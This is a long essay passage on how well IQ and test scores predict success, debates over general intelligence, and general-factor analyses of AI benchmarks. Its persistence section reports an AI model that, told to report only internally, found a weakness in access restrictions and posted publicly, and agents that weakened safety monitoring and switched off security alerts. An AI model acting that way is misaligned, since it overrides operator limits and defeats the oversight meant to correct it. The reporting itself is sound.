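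Parents' status predicts success nearly as well as test scores do. Strenze also compared the two predictors within the same samples, which removes differences between studies. For occupation, test scores did significantly better in seven of 14 samples and parents' status in none. For income, test scores did better in two of 12 samples and parents' status in three. The percentages in a column overlap, because children of educated parents tend to have higher scores and better grades, so adding them up doesn't show how much is left for other causes.

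Strenze raised all the correlations to allow for errors in measurement. People who retake an intelligence test some months later get scores that correlate at about 0.83 with their first ones, and people who report their income twice are about equally consistent. The average correlation between scores and income was 0.19 before correction and 0.19 ÷ √(0.83 × 0.83) = 0.23 after it. The corrected figure is the better estimate of how closely ability and income are related. For predicting a person's income from an actual test score, the uncorrected figure is the right one, and it means that scores explain under 4% of the variance in income.

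The correlation with income also rose with age, from close to zero in the early twenties to 0.27 in the early thirties and 0.31 in the late thirties, so a study of recent graduates would find almost no link between intelligence and pay. Strenze found no clear trend over the 20th century in how well intelligence predicted success. This counts against the argument in *The Bell Curve* (1994), by Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray, that Western societies were increasingly sorting people by mental ability.

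Education and pay may be the wrong outcomes for testing the argument about power. Strenze's thesis also lists other researchers' meta-analyses, some of which concern influence over people. Test scores correlated at 0.25 with becoming the leader of a group, 0.10 with popularity in a group and 0.07 with success in negotiations, so they explained 6%, 1% and 0.5% of the variance respectively. The negotiation figure comes from only five studies with 862 people, but if it is roughly right, the skill that tests measure gives one person little advantage over another in negotiations. None of these figures concerns the gap between humans and chimpanzees, which Yudkowsky considers the relevant comparison.

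### What the scores stand for

A correlation between scores and success could arise in several ways. High scorers may do difficult work better. Or wealthy and educated parents may help their children get both high scores and good careers. Strenze adds a third possibility, that the score itself helps people get ahead. American universities have long used the SAT and the ACT, entrance exams that correlate strongly with IQ tests, to choose students, so a high score could lead to a good job even if it measured nothing useful.

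Test scores and family background each predict success when studies hold the other constant, and Strenze concluded that both have effects of their own. Marks (2022), in *Cognitive ability has powerful, widespread and robust effects on social stratification*, argues more strongly against attributing the effect of ability to family background. He used the 1979 and 1997 National Longitudinal Surveys of Youth, which follow young Americans into adulthood, to study school grades, education, occupation, income and wealth. Strenze also used these surveys, so the two studies are not fully independent.

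*Occupational Success Across the Lifespan* (2025) used data on 4,374 people from a German study that began testing children's intelligence at about age 12 and followed them to nearly 40. Among people with similar family backgrounds, those who had scored one standard deviation higher as children earned about 13% more in their first job, or roughly €200 on an average monthly salary of €1,540. Their jobs also ranked 8 points higher on a status scale that runs from about 14 for a cleaner to 89 for a judge. Family background mattered about half as much for both pay and job status.

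When participants were nearly 40, their childhood scores no longer had a statistically significant effect on income, though they still predicted status. This seems to conflict with Strenze's finding that the link with income strengthens in people's thirties. One possible reason is that 63% of the German participants were women, many of whom may have been working part-time by then, and the study recorded monthly rather than hourly pay.

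After controlling for years of education, the German researchers found that neither childhood test scores nor family background had a separate effect on income. Childhood ability could still raise income indirectly, if high scorers stay in school longer and the extra schooling leads to better jobs. But the result suggests that a clever child who leaves school early loses most of the advantage, at least in Germany, where employers rely heavily on specific qualifications. The study can't show whether the extra years of schooling taught useful skills or mainly provided a certificate that employers wanted.

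### The dispute over job performance

People who think intelligence matters a great deal often cite a higher figure, the correlation of 0.51 between test scores and job performance that the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter reported in 1998. That would explain 26% of the variance in performance. In 2022, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that such figures were far too high. They estimated the correlation at 0.31, which would explain about 10%.

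The main disagreement is about range restriction. Employers can rate the work only of people they hired, whose test scores vary less than those of all applicants, and this lowers the correlation between scores and ratings. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards, by more when the difference in spread is larger. The standard formula raises a correlation of 0.31 among employees to 0.34 among applicants if the employees' scores spread 90% as widely as the applicants', and to 0.44 if they spread 67% as widely, the figure Hunter used.

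Sackett and his colleagues pointed out that in about 80% of the studies, the people tested already had the job. The employer must have chosen them in some other way, such as an interview. Even if interview results correlated at 0.5 with test scores, hiring by interview would leave the spread of test scores at 90% or more of its original width, unless the employer hired fewer than one applicant in ten. Earlier researchers had worked out the correction for this narrowing from studies in which employers tested the applicants, and then applied it to every study.

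Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, replied that Sackett's team had reasoned about the spread of scores without measuring it. Most of the studies used the General Aptitude Test Battery, a US government test whose manual gives the spread of scores in every group. Hunter had compared these with the whole working population and found that scores varied much less within the groups. Besides interviews, the spread narrows because people drift towards jobs that suit them, employers dismiss some of the weakest, and the strongest move up. *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* adds that employers have long regarded mental ability as one of the best predictors of performance, so many may have selected for it even where researchers assumed they had not.

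The two sides are partly answering different questions. An employer wants to know how well a test predicts performance among the people who apply. Someone asking how much ability matters for doing a job wants to know how well the test would predict performance among people in general, including those who would never apply. The larger correction comes closer to answering the second question.

This gap between applicants and the general population seems to have widened. *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates* (Steel and Fariborzi, 2024) examined 649 correlations from four periods. In the oldest data, with the old corrections, test scores explained as much as 42.3% of the variance in performance, but in the newest they explained as little as 2.6%. Steel and Fariborzi attribute the drop to employers increasingly asking for degrees, which makes applicants for a given job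 similar in ability before anyone tests them. If so, ability may matter as much as ever for getting into a profession, while differences in ability within it matter less.

*A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* pooled 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and also found a low correlation of 0.16, or 0.22 after corrections. With the corrected correlation, cognitive ability explains about 5% of the variance in job performance, the same as Strenze's figure for income.

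However, most such studies measure performance by supervisors' ratings. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* cites a large US Army project in which test scores correlated at 0.15 with ratings by supervisors and fellow soldiers, but at 0.65 with soldiers' general proficiency at their work. Both figures are corrected for range restriction. A supervisor's rating may reflect likeability and effort as well as skill. If so, ratings are a poor measure of who does the job best, though they may still predict who gets promoted.

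Lower figures for mental ability change its rank among hiring methods. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), by Sackett's team, ranks structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same planned questions, first at 0.42 and tests of job knowledge second at 0.40. Ones and Viswesvaran reply that mental ability is a main cause of job knowledge, so scores on knowledge tests partly reflect ability. Both continued the argument with Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues in *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (2025). Even the old figure of 0.51 would leave about three quarters of the variance in performance to other factors, such as persistence and social skill.

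### Whether the gain stops at the top

An average correlation could hide a limit beyond which the relationship weakens, like the IQ threshold that some psychologists propose for creativity. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) reported a similar pattern among 59,000 Swedish men, comparing their scores on the military enlistment test with their later wages. Average scores rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in wages.

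Occupational prestige showed a similar but weaker pattern. According to Linköping University (2023), differences in prestige among accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to their cognitive ability. University of Amsterdam (2023), reporting the same research, quotes the view that luck and the social environment people are born into probably play a major role at the top. It adds that the study covered only Swedish men and only cognitive skills, so other abilities might still separate the highest earners from the rest.

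The plateau is in the average score of people at each income, and average income can still keep rising with score. Suppose that 1,000 people in a population of 10,000 are gifted, and that a tenth of the gifted people and a fiftieth of the others reach a high income. That gives 100 gifted high earners and 180 others. If luck alone then makes one in ten high earners very rich, the very rich include 10 gifted people and 18 others. Gifted people make up 36% of both the high earners and the very rich, so average ability is flat between the two levels. But a gifted person is still five times as likely as anyone else to become very rich.

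Even so, the plateau would be evidence that something other than test scores determines who moves from a high income to a very high one. In the example that was luck, but it could also be ambition, family money or contacts.

Data from Finland cast doubt on whether the plateau is general. Terviö's preliminary note *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023) uses military test scores and the earnings of more than 330,000 men aged 35 to 45. The Finnish and Swedish results look almost the same for the lower 90% of earners. Above that point, average test scores level off in Sweden but rise more steeply with earnings in Finland. Finns in the top 1% of earnings averaged about the 80th percentile on the test, 12 percentile points above men at the 90th percentile of earnings. The difference between men at the 80th and 90th percentiles of earnings was only 8 points. Of the men in the top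 1%, 29% had the highest of the test's nine grades.

Terviö could not explain the difference between the countries. One possibility is that business owners can turn their earnings into capital income, which the earnings figures leave out. Another is that some future top earners did not try hard on the Swedish test, which men took before military service, while Finns took theirs in the first weeks of service. The official Finnish figures also replace every wage in the top 1% with a single typical value, for privacy or a similar reason. They therefore cannot show whether the very highest earners, the group in dispute, score higher than the rest of the top 1%.

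The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began at Johns Hopkins University in 1971, provides evidence that differences in ability matter even among exceptional people. Its researchers, later led by Camilla Benbow and David Lubinski, have followed people who were in the top 1% for ability at about age 13. Ordinary school tests cannot rank such children because many of them get nearly everything right, so the researchers gave them the SAT, which is meant for university applicants several years older. Children in the top quarter of this group later earned doctorates and patents, and published scientific research, more often than those in the bottom quarter.

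The Swedish and American findings can both be true. The Swedish researchers grouped men by income and looked back at their scores, while the Americans grouped children by score and looked at their later outcomes. The studies also compare different levels of ability. The Swedish test has only nine grades, and the highest is meant to contain about the top 4% of people, so someone who barely makes the top 4% gets the same grade as the best mathematician in the country.

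The studies also measure different outcomes. A patent or a proof requires solving a problem that nobody else has solved, and a little more ability may decide who solves it first, as in Grace's example of problems that only the best mind can solve. Terviö notes that about 7% of Finnish men with the highest score on a visual puzzle test became inventors, compared with less than 1% of those who scored below the middle. A wage also depends on the employer, the industry and how well a person bargains, and none of these necessarily improves with a higher test score. The American children had also volunteered or been entered by their parents or teachers, so the highest scorers may have differed from the rest in encouragement as well as ability.

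*Comparing Linear and Nonlinear Effects of Cognitive Ability on Life Outcomes* looked for a level beyond which ability stops helping or does harm, using four studies that followed 48,558 people in the United States and Britain. It linked higher ability in youth to better results in most areas of work, education, health and social life, and found no threshold beyond which higher scores stopped helping. This is good evidence against a general threshold at an IQ of 120, but weaker evidence about billionaires or presidents, since even a sample of that size contains very few of them.

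### The arithmetic of extremes

As with power, the people with the highest incomes need not be the cleverest. If income and test scores both follow a bell curve, the best guess for a person's score is

expected score = correlation × income

with both measured in standard deviations from the average. Take someone whose income is three standard deviations above average, which is true of about one person in 740. With Strenze's correlation of 0.23, the expected score is 0.23 × 3, or about 0.7 standard deviations above average. On the IQ scale that is 100 + 0.7 × 15, or about 110, which about a quarter of the population exceeds.

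The IQ scores of people with this income would still vary almost as much as everyone else's, with a standard deviation of about 14.6 points instead of 15. About a quarter of these very high earners would score below the population average, and fewer than one in a hundred would score above 145.

The main reason is that far more people have ordinary scores. For every person with an IQ above 145, more than 150 have an IQ between 105 and 115. Each of them is less likely to become rich, but together they have far more chances. By the same formula, a person with an IQ of 145 is nearly nine times as likely as a person with an IQ of 100 to earn at least that much. Ability can therefore greatly improve someone's chances even though most people who succeed have unremarkable scores.

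If the correlation between IQ and income is 0.23, someone with an IQ of 145 has an expected income 0.7 standard deviations above average, ahead of about three quarters of the population but far from the top. A starving professor and a billionaire chief executive with a lower IQ are both unsurprising at that correlation, and neither would be very surprising if it were 0.5.

The formula is only a rough guide to real incomes, which have a much longer upper tail than a bell curve. Researchers often use the logarithm of income to reduce this problem. The formula also assumes that expected scores rise steadily with income, but in Sweden they plateaued. For the top 1% of earners, whose incomes would average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean on a bell curve, the formula predicts an average IQ of about 109. The Swedish figure was about 115, so wages there must follow scores more closely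 than Strenze's average suggests, at least up to the plateau.

### Chief executives and politicians

In *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (2018), Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer linked more than a million men's scores on the same Swedish tests to records of who later ran a company. The typical chief executive of a large company had scored in the top 17% on the intelligence test at about 18, which corresponds to an IQ of about 114. That is close to the average for the highest earners and about the same as for Swedish doctors.

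The chief executives stood out more when the intelligence test was combined with the psychologist's interview rating and height. On that combined measure, the typical head of a large company was in the top 5%. But 5% of a million men is 50,000, far more than the number of large companies in Sweden. Most men who scored that well never ran one, so these traits improved a man's chances but were far from determining who got the job.

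In *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and colleagues found that Swedish politicians scored higher on average for both intelligence and leadership than the people they represented. Because children from privileged families might both do better on tests and find it easier to enter politics, the researchers also compared people from the same family, and the politicians still scored higher. The politicians' parents had incomes and occupations spread much like those of the population, so most politicians did not come from rich homes.

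This is good evidence that Swedish politics selects for ability, and it counts against the idea that authority is unrelated to what tests measure. In Sweden, parties draw up candidate lists, and party members who have worked with someone for years may judge competence better than voters who see only a campaign. Selection for ability could be weaker where a famous name or a private fortune is enough to win a nomination.

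## Whether there is one general ability

Researchers can sum up a person's mental abilities in one score only because people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) reports that studies across many populations and cultures find overwhelmingly positive correlations between mental tests. The general factor, called g, usually accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance in a set of tests. Separately designed sets of tests give nearly the same factor, with correlations above 0.95, so g is not just a product of one test's questions.

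David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute distinguishes this statistical pattern from "psychological g", a single mental capacity that would cause it. The pattern could exist without that capacity.

### Three explanations for the same scores

Spearman thought that a common "mental energy" powers all intellectual work. Later researchers proposed other common causes, such as the brain's speed or efficiency, or a single network of brain regions. If any of these proposals is right, a person with an advantage in that one respect will tend to do better at all intellectual work.

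The psychologist Godfrey Thomson offered a different explanation in 1916. He thought that each test draws on many small, separate mental processes, and that two tests correlate because they share some of them. A recent version of the idea is called process overlap theory.

On a third account, mutualism, abilities start out unrelated but strengthen each other as a child develops. For example, a child who reads well learns more from a maths book, and practice in maths may then help with puzzles.

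Dice can show why the correlations fit all three. Suppose that each person's abilities depend on a roll of coloured dice, and that three test scores come from the dice in one of these ways:

| Explanation | Reading | Arithmetic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common cause | white + red | white + blue | white + green |
| Shared processes | red + blue | red + green | blue + green |
| Abilities that strengthen each other | red + ¼ blue + ¼ green | blue + ¼ red + ¼ green | green + ¼ red + ¼ blue |

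In every row, any two of the scores correlate at exactly 0.5. With a common cause or shared processes, each score uses two dice, and any two scores have one die in common. With mutualism, the variation that reading and arithmetic share is ¼ + ¼ + 1/16, or 0.5625 times the variance of one die. Each score's variance is 1 + 1/16 + 1/16, or 1.125 times the variance of one die, and dividing 0.5625 by 1.125 gives 0.5.

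From the correlations alone, a researcher would calculate the same general factor each time, accounting for two-thirds of the variance. But only the white die is a general ability of the kind Spearman had in mind. Under shared processes, no die counts towards all three scores, and under mutualism, the abilities start out unrelated.

Researchers could tell the explanations apart by looking at how abilities change, which scores from a single day don't show. Raising the white die would raise all three scores at once. If the shared-processes explanation is right, raising the red die would raise the reading and arithmetic scores but not the puzzle score. If mutualism is right, an early boost to reading should gradually spread to other abilities, and correlations should be weaker in young children than in adults.

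If mental abilities have a common cause, an engineer building a mind would improve all of them by improving that one thing, but if they rely on shared processes, there might be hundreds of things to improve.

### LeCun, Hassabis and chess

All three explanations concern differences between people. The breadth of human ability is a separate question, which two prominent AI researchers debated publicly in December 2025. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he thinks the term refers to human-level intelligence, which he considers highly specialised. He said people are bad at chess because they lack the memory to search through possible moves as a computer does. In *Learning Abstractions*,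 a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says that if people had general intelligence, a $30 gadget could not beat them at chess.

LeCun also explained why people might not notice their limits. He said that "we're general in all of the problems that we can imagine", but that there are many problems we cannot imagine (Fast Company, 2025).

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence means doing well across every environment a computer could simulate, as in Legg and Hutter's measure. Hassabis made the weaker claim that a general system could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program, and Hassabis regards human brains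 and large AI models as approximate Turing machines. He also found it amazing that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

His argument about Turing machines is weaker than it looks. A home computer from the 1980s would also be a Turing machine if it had unlimited memory, and nobody would call it generally intelligent. We can infer little about what a machine can learn in a lifetime from what it could do with unlimited time.

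His point about inventing chess is better. Evolution did not prepare anyone for chess, so people's ability to learn it is an example of general intelligence, in the sense of being able to learn a broad range of things. Losing to a computer shows that human chess ability is limited to well below what is possible, but people can still learn the game. LeCun's example counts against treating human ability as the most that a mind could achieve.

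### The no-free-lunch theorem

LeCun and three colleagues make his case at greater length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They reply to Hassabis that people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

The fraction of possible problems that a mind can solve is certainly tiny. Imagine ten switches, each up or down, and a rule that decides whether a lamp is on for each setting. Ten switches have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, settings, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, a number with 309 digits. Nearly all of these rules have no pattern and can be learned only by memorising 1,024 separate answers. But by this count every possible mind is narrow, including any superintelligence, and most problems that people and machines face in practice have patterns.

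Both sides of the dispute refer to the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Goldfeder and colleagues describe it as showing that no single learning or optimisation method works best for every problem. Suppose a lamp is either on or off each day, and a learner sees it for three days and guesses the fourth. Whatever happens on the first three days, two of the 16 possible four-day sequences remain, one with the lamp on for the fourth day and one with it off. If all 16 are equally likely, a learner who expects patterns to continue and one who expects them to break will each be right half the time.

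One learner can therefore beat another only if some sequences are more likely than others. Real lamps tend to stay on or off for a reason, so expecting patterns to continue usually works. The theorem rules out a method that is best at every conceivable problem, but not one that is very good at every problem likely to come up. Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialise somewhat in the kinds of problems it learns from, so the theorem cannot settle his disagreement with LeCun.

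Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that limited resources favor specialization. A system that spread a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks should do better at those. They cite AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, and doubt that the same AI should also fold laundry.

This argument assumes that learning one task helps little with the others. But arithmetic is useful in both bookkeeping and carpentry, so someone who has learned it for one trade will learn the other faster than someone starting from nothing. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning one task can help with related ones, but point out that training a system on conflicting tasks can make it worse at them. How far a generalist falls behind a specialist therefore depends on how much the tasks have in common.

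They want AI researchers to stop aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI). They think a useful goal must be achievable, consistent and measurable. They reject Legg and Hutter's definition as unachievable. They call Hassabis's definition, a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can, inconsistent because it uses the word "general" for a limited set of abilities. They consider OpenAI's definition, a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, impossible to measure because the list of tasks to test keeps growing.

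Their replacement is "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the ability to learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do and to learn useful tasks that humans cannot. They would measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills.

Such a system could learn a far wider range of things than any person, so the proposal mostly renames the idea. It does shift attention from what a system can already do to how fast it learns, which is closer to what separates humans from chimpanzees. But Goldfeder and colleagues leave open which tasks count as useful, and combining learning speeds on thousands of tasks into one figure requires deciding how much each task matters.

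### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do. But they argue that there is no correct list of goals and environments and no correct way to weight them, so any choice is arbitrary and minds do not fall on a single scale from less to more intelligent.

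Suppose an AI system scores 90 at mathematics and 30 at handling household objects, while a person scores 50 and 60. If the skills count equally, the system averages 60 and the person 55. If handling objects counts twice as much, the system averages 50 and the person about 57.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange". A strange intelligence can be superhuman in some areas and weak in others, and even in its best areas it can make mistakes that few people would make. For instance, a program that recognises images can mislabel a photograph that someone has altered in a way people cannot see. Critics take this as proof that such programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in which the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that humans do not notice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel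 also compare these errors to optical illusions, which people do not regard as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

Neither a bizarre mistake on one task nor a high IQ score shows whether an AI system has broad ability. An IQ score may indicate a person's wider abilities because the two go together in humans, but they need not go together in a machine.

Their case is weaker where they cite the psychologist Howard Gardner for the view that different intellectual skills correlate poorly in humans. Most research since Spearman has found positive correlations between almost all such skills, though many are modest.

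Their objection to a single scale applies only when each side is better at something, because otherwise the weights given to different abilities don't change the ranking. If one system were better than a person at everything, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's example of the sister who is better at two thousand things, it would rank higher under any weighting. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect humans to keep some advantages as long as human and AI architectures differ. A different architecture is a good reason to expect uneven abilities, but a system with very uneven abilities can still exceed humans at its weakest skill.

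### A general factor in AI models

If AI abilities were as unrelated as this picture might suggest, a model's score on one benchmark would be a poor predictor of its score on another. Krakauer tested this by treating AI models as test-takers and benchmarks as questions. He collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, though only 42% of the possible scores were available. All 28 correlations between pairs of the eight benchmarks with enough data were positive, ranging from 0.42 to 0.96.

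He then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. If that sum captures nearly all the variation, one number can summarize a model's scores. For the 19 models with scores on five benchmarks (general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science), it captured 90% of the variance, well above the 40% to 60% typical for people.

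However, comparing the figures is misleading because newer models are better than older ones at almost everything. Similarly, a study that tested children aged 5 to 15 together would find that shoe size correlates with vocabulary, because both increase with age. Krakauer therefore estimated how each benchmark's scores rise with release date and analyzed only how far each model was above or below that trend. The share fell to 77%, which is still high. But this adjustment does not remove differences in size and training budget between models released in the same month, so the general factor could partly measure how much a company spent.

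Krakauer also grouped the models by release date, using four of the benchmarks. The first component captured 92% of the variance among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among the next seven, and 64% among the four released after that. He links the fall to new models that reason at length before answering, and suggests that AI systems are becoming more specialised.

The evidence for a fall is weak. Four models are too few to show much, as Krakauer says. Top models were also nearing full marks on some of the older benchmarks, and range restriction weakens correlations among similar models, as it does among similar students. When Krakauer added the models one by one and recalculated for the whole group each time, the first component always captured at least 90% of the variance, and ended at 93%.

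He also finds signs of specialisation beneath the general factor. After he removed that factor from the five-benchmark scores, the remaining correlations were mostly negative, averaging −0.24. But the average would be about −0.25 even if the remainders were otherwise random. All five benchmarks count about equally towards the factor, so each model's five remainders add up to roughly zero, and a high one has to come with low ones. The pattern within the remainders is more informative. Models with high remainders in advanced science tended to have high ones in competition mathematics, and the same was true of programming and school arithmetic, which could reflect two real clusters of skill.

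Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies the same kind of analysis to many more tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used the data behind an index that combines 39 benchmarks. The first component captured about half the variance, and the benchmarks that counted most towards it all had positive weights. Models scored high on a much smaller second component if they were good at using computers and at office tasks but relatively poor at vision and difficult mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI called it "Claudiness".

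Epoch AI reports that model rankings on two benchmarks of the same type have a median correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.68 for benchmarks of different types. Rankings on a coding benchmark and a maths benchmark therefore agree almost as well as rankings on two maths benchmarks, although Epoch AI warns that comparing models released years apart inflates these correlations.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce the single large component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs all tasks, and raising it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but companies work on all of them because customers want them all. The scores look much the same in both, so it is hard to tell which world we are in. Psychologists have the same difficulty with g, but in the contingent world the common cause is a company's budget and priorities.

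AI systems have shown both narrow and general ability. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, whereas early large language models, trained only to predict text, overtook specialised systems at many language tasks. Epoch AI takes "Claudiness" as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. In a contingent world, AI abilities could continue to rise in all areas, but only while companies keep paying for each improvement.

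Other analyses disagree about the number of factors. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023 (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found one the same year. Krakauer cites a later study of 591 models by Ilić and Gilles Gignac, in which one factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac concluded that the benchmarks mainly measure achievement, meaning accumulated knowledge and skill, and found little evidence that the models can reason about unfamiliar problems.

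People's beliefs about intelligence affect how they interpret test results. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) distinguishes realists, who think intelligence is a single capacity found in different degrees in all systems, from pluralists, who think it is many abilities that cannot be compared on a single scale. When larger models improve on many benchmarks, realists see progress towards general intelligence, while pluralists see better performance on particular tests.

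In *On the Measure of a Model*, the same three researchers, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), suggest avoiding the question by measuring a model's expected performance across a wide range of tasks, without assuming that any single ability produces it. A system could be broad because it has one powerful ability or because it has ten thousand narrow ones. This sensibly separates breadth from its causes, but the average still depends on which tasks are included, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel would point out.

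### Knowing and guessing

Leading models with nearly equal overall scores can be further apart on a test that penalises guessing. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57 on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

Artificial Analysis also runs a test of factual knowledge, AA-Omniscience, in which models may decline to answer. A model's "hallucination rate" is its wrong answers as a share of its wrong answers and declined questions combined. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, answers 20 wrongly and declines 20 has a rate of 50%. The overall score, between −100 and 100, subtracts points for wrong answers and gives 0 to a model that always declines. Tom's Hardware reports that Gemini 4 Carbon had the best overall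 score, 54. That is ten points above the 44 of GPT-6 Astra, which Artificial Analysis had listed first before Gemini 4 came out. The two models were only two points apart on the general index.

On the same results page, Claude Fable 5.1 had the most correct answers, 67%, but MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. Declining to answer takes little knowledge, and a model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero.

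How readily a model guesses may depend more on what its developers rewarded in training than on its abilities, just as pupils learn to guess in exams that do not penalise wrong answers. If so, the tendency to guess is more like a trait such as caution than a mental ability, and differences in guessing are only weak evidence against a general ability in AI models. These differences could still matter more than a point or two on the index to someone relying on a model's answers.

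## Which ingredients of success AI systems have

Developers can probably make a model guess less without making it any better at reasoning. Persistence, creativity and ambition might also be separable from problem-solving ability, or they might tend to increase with it, as scores on different benchmarks largely increase together. If they are separable, a system that only solves problems well would depend on people for much of what success requires. Whether they are separable is hard to study in humans, because nobody can give a person more persistence and leave everything else unchanged. AI developers can come closer by training a model further and comparing it with a copy saved beforehand.

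### Persistence

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős that among n points on a flat surface, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows barely faster than n. OpenAI had designed the model to work by itself for very long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), earlier models had stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a technical limit, but when staff began to use the new model, it often kept trying, including by looking for ways round the limit.

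In a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun, entrants try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI's model found a better way to slow down learning towards the end of training. It had been instructed to report this only on the company's internal chat, but it followed the contest rules, under which entrants submit results to a public website. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the restrictions on outside access and then posted its result. Earlier models had given up on that step.

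OpenAI attributes the difference to persistence, although the new model may also have been better at finding weaknesses. Persistence alone could have a large effect. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, a model that stops after five attempts succeeds about 10% of the time, and one that makes 100 attempts succeeds about 87% of the time.

The calculation fails if the attempts are all alike, because a model that keeps repeating a method that cannot work is stuck in a loop. A developer can add crude persistence to almost any model with a short program that restarts it whenever it stops, but that program doesn't help the model recognise that its method cannot work. OpenAI's model also got stuck at times. In one session every command it gave hung, so it tried to shut down every program it had permission to stop, and that command hung too.

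The case is weak evidence that persistence comes automatically with problem-solving ability, because OpenAI had built the model for long tasks. Some other abilities that long tasks require did not improve at the same pace. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and it had to train that ability separately before the model stayed within its instructions for longer.

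OpenAI paused access to the model, added a monitor that reviews whole sessions instead of single actions, and then restored limited access. In October 2026 it disclosed further cases, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* mentions an agent that switched off security alerts because a user had told it not to send chat messages. OpenAI said the cause might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. If over-persistence was the cause, the agents needed no aims of their own to override a limit. An agent trained to get past obstacles may treat a limit its operator set on purpose as another obstacle.

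### Creativity

In June 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao predicted large collaborations in which humans would still do the creative parts of mathematics and AI would do most of the technical work, according to a magazine profile that Willison (2026) quotes. Four months later OpenAI published a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which specialists had failed to prove for many years.

The conjecture concerns equations such as x − y = 3, where the unknowns are positions on a clock with p hours. Each equation fixes how far apart two unknowns are. If all the equations can hold at once, they are easy to solve, because anyone can pick a value for one unknown and work out the others from it. But suppose a random 1% of the equations are wrong and nobody knows which. A chain of 100 equations is then free of errors only about 37% of the time, and each error spoils everything worked out after it.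 The conjecture states that when p is large enough, even finding values that satisfy 1% of the equations is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for doing so would also provide fast solutions to a huge class of problems that have no known fast solution. According to the Simons Foundation's *Approximately Hard*, the consequence is that even good approximate answers to many of the problems people would most like to solve are out of a computer's reach.

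Proofs of this kind encode the value of each unknown as a long string, so that a checker can detect a badly written string by reading a few places in it. Aaronson (2026) reports in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* that earlier attempts relied on two such codes, the Long Code and the Hadamard Code, and failed because of the limitations of each. OpenAI's model found a new code, based on trees, that avoids both sets of limitations. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin who is married to Aaronson, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. She said in October that the proof uses a completely new construction, and has since described it as "Hadamard with a noise test". OpenAI also published a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically.

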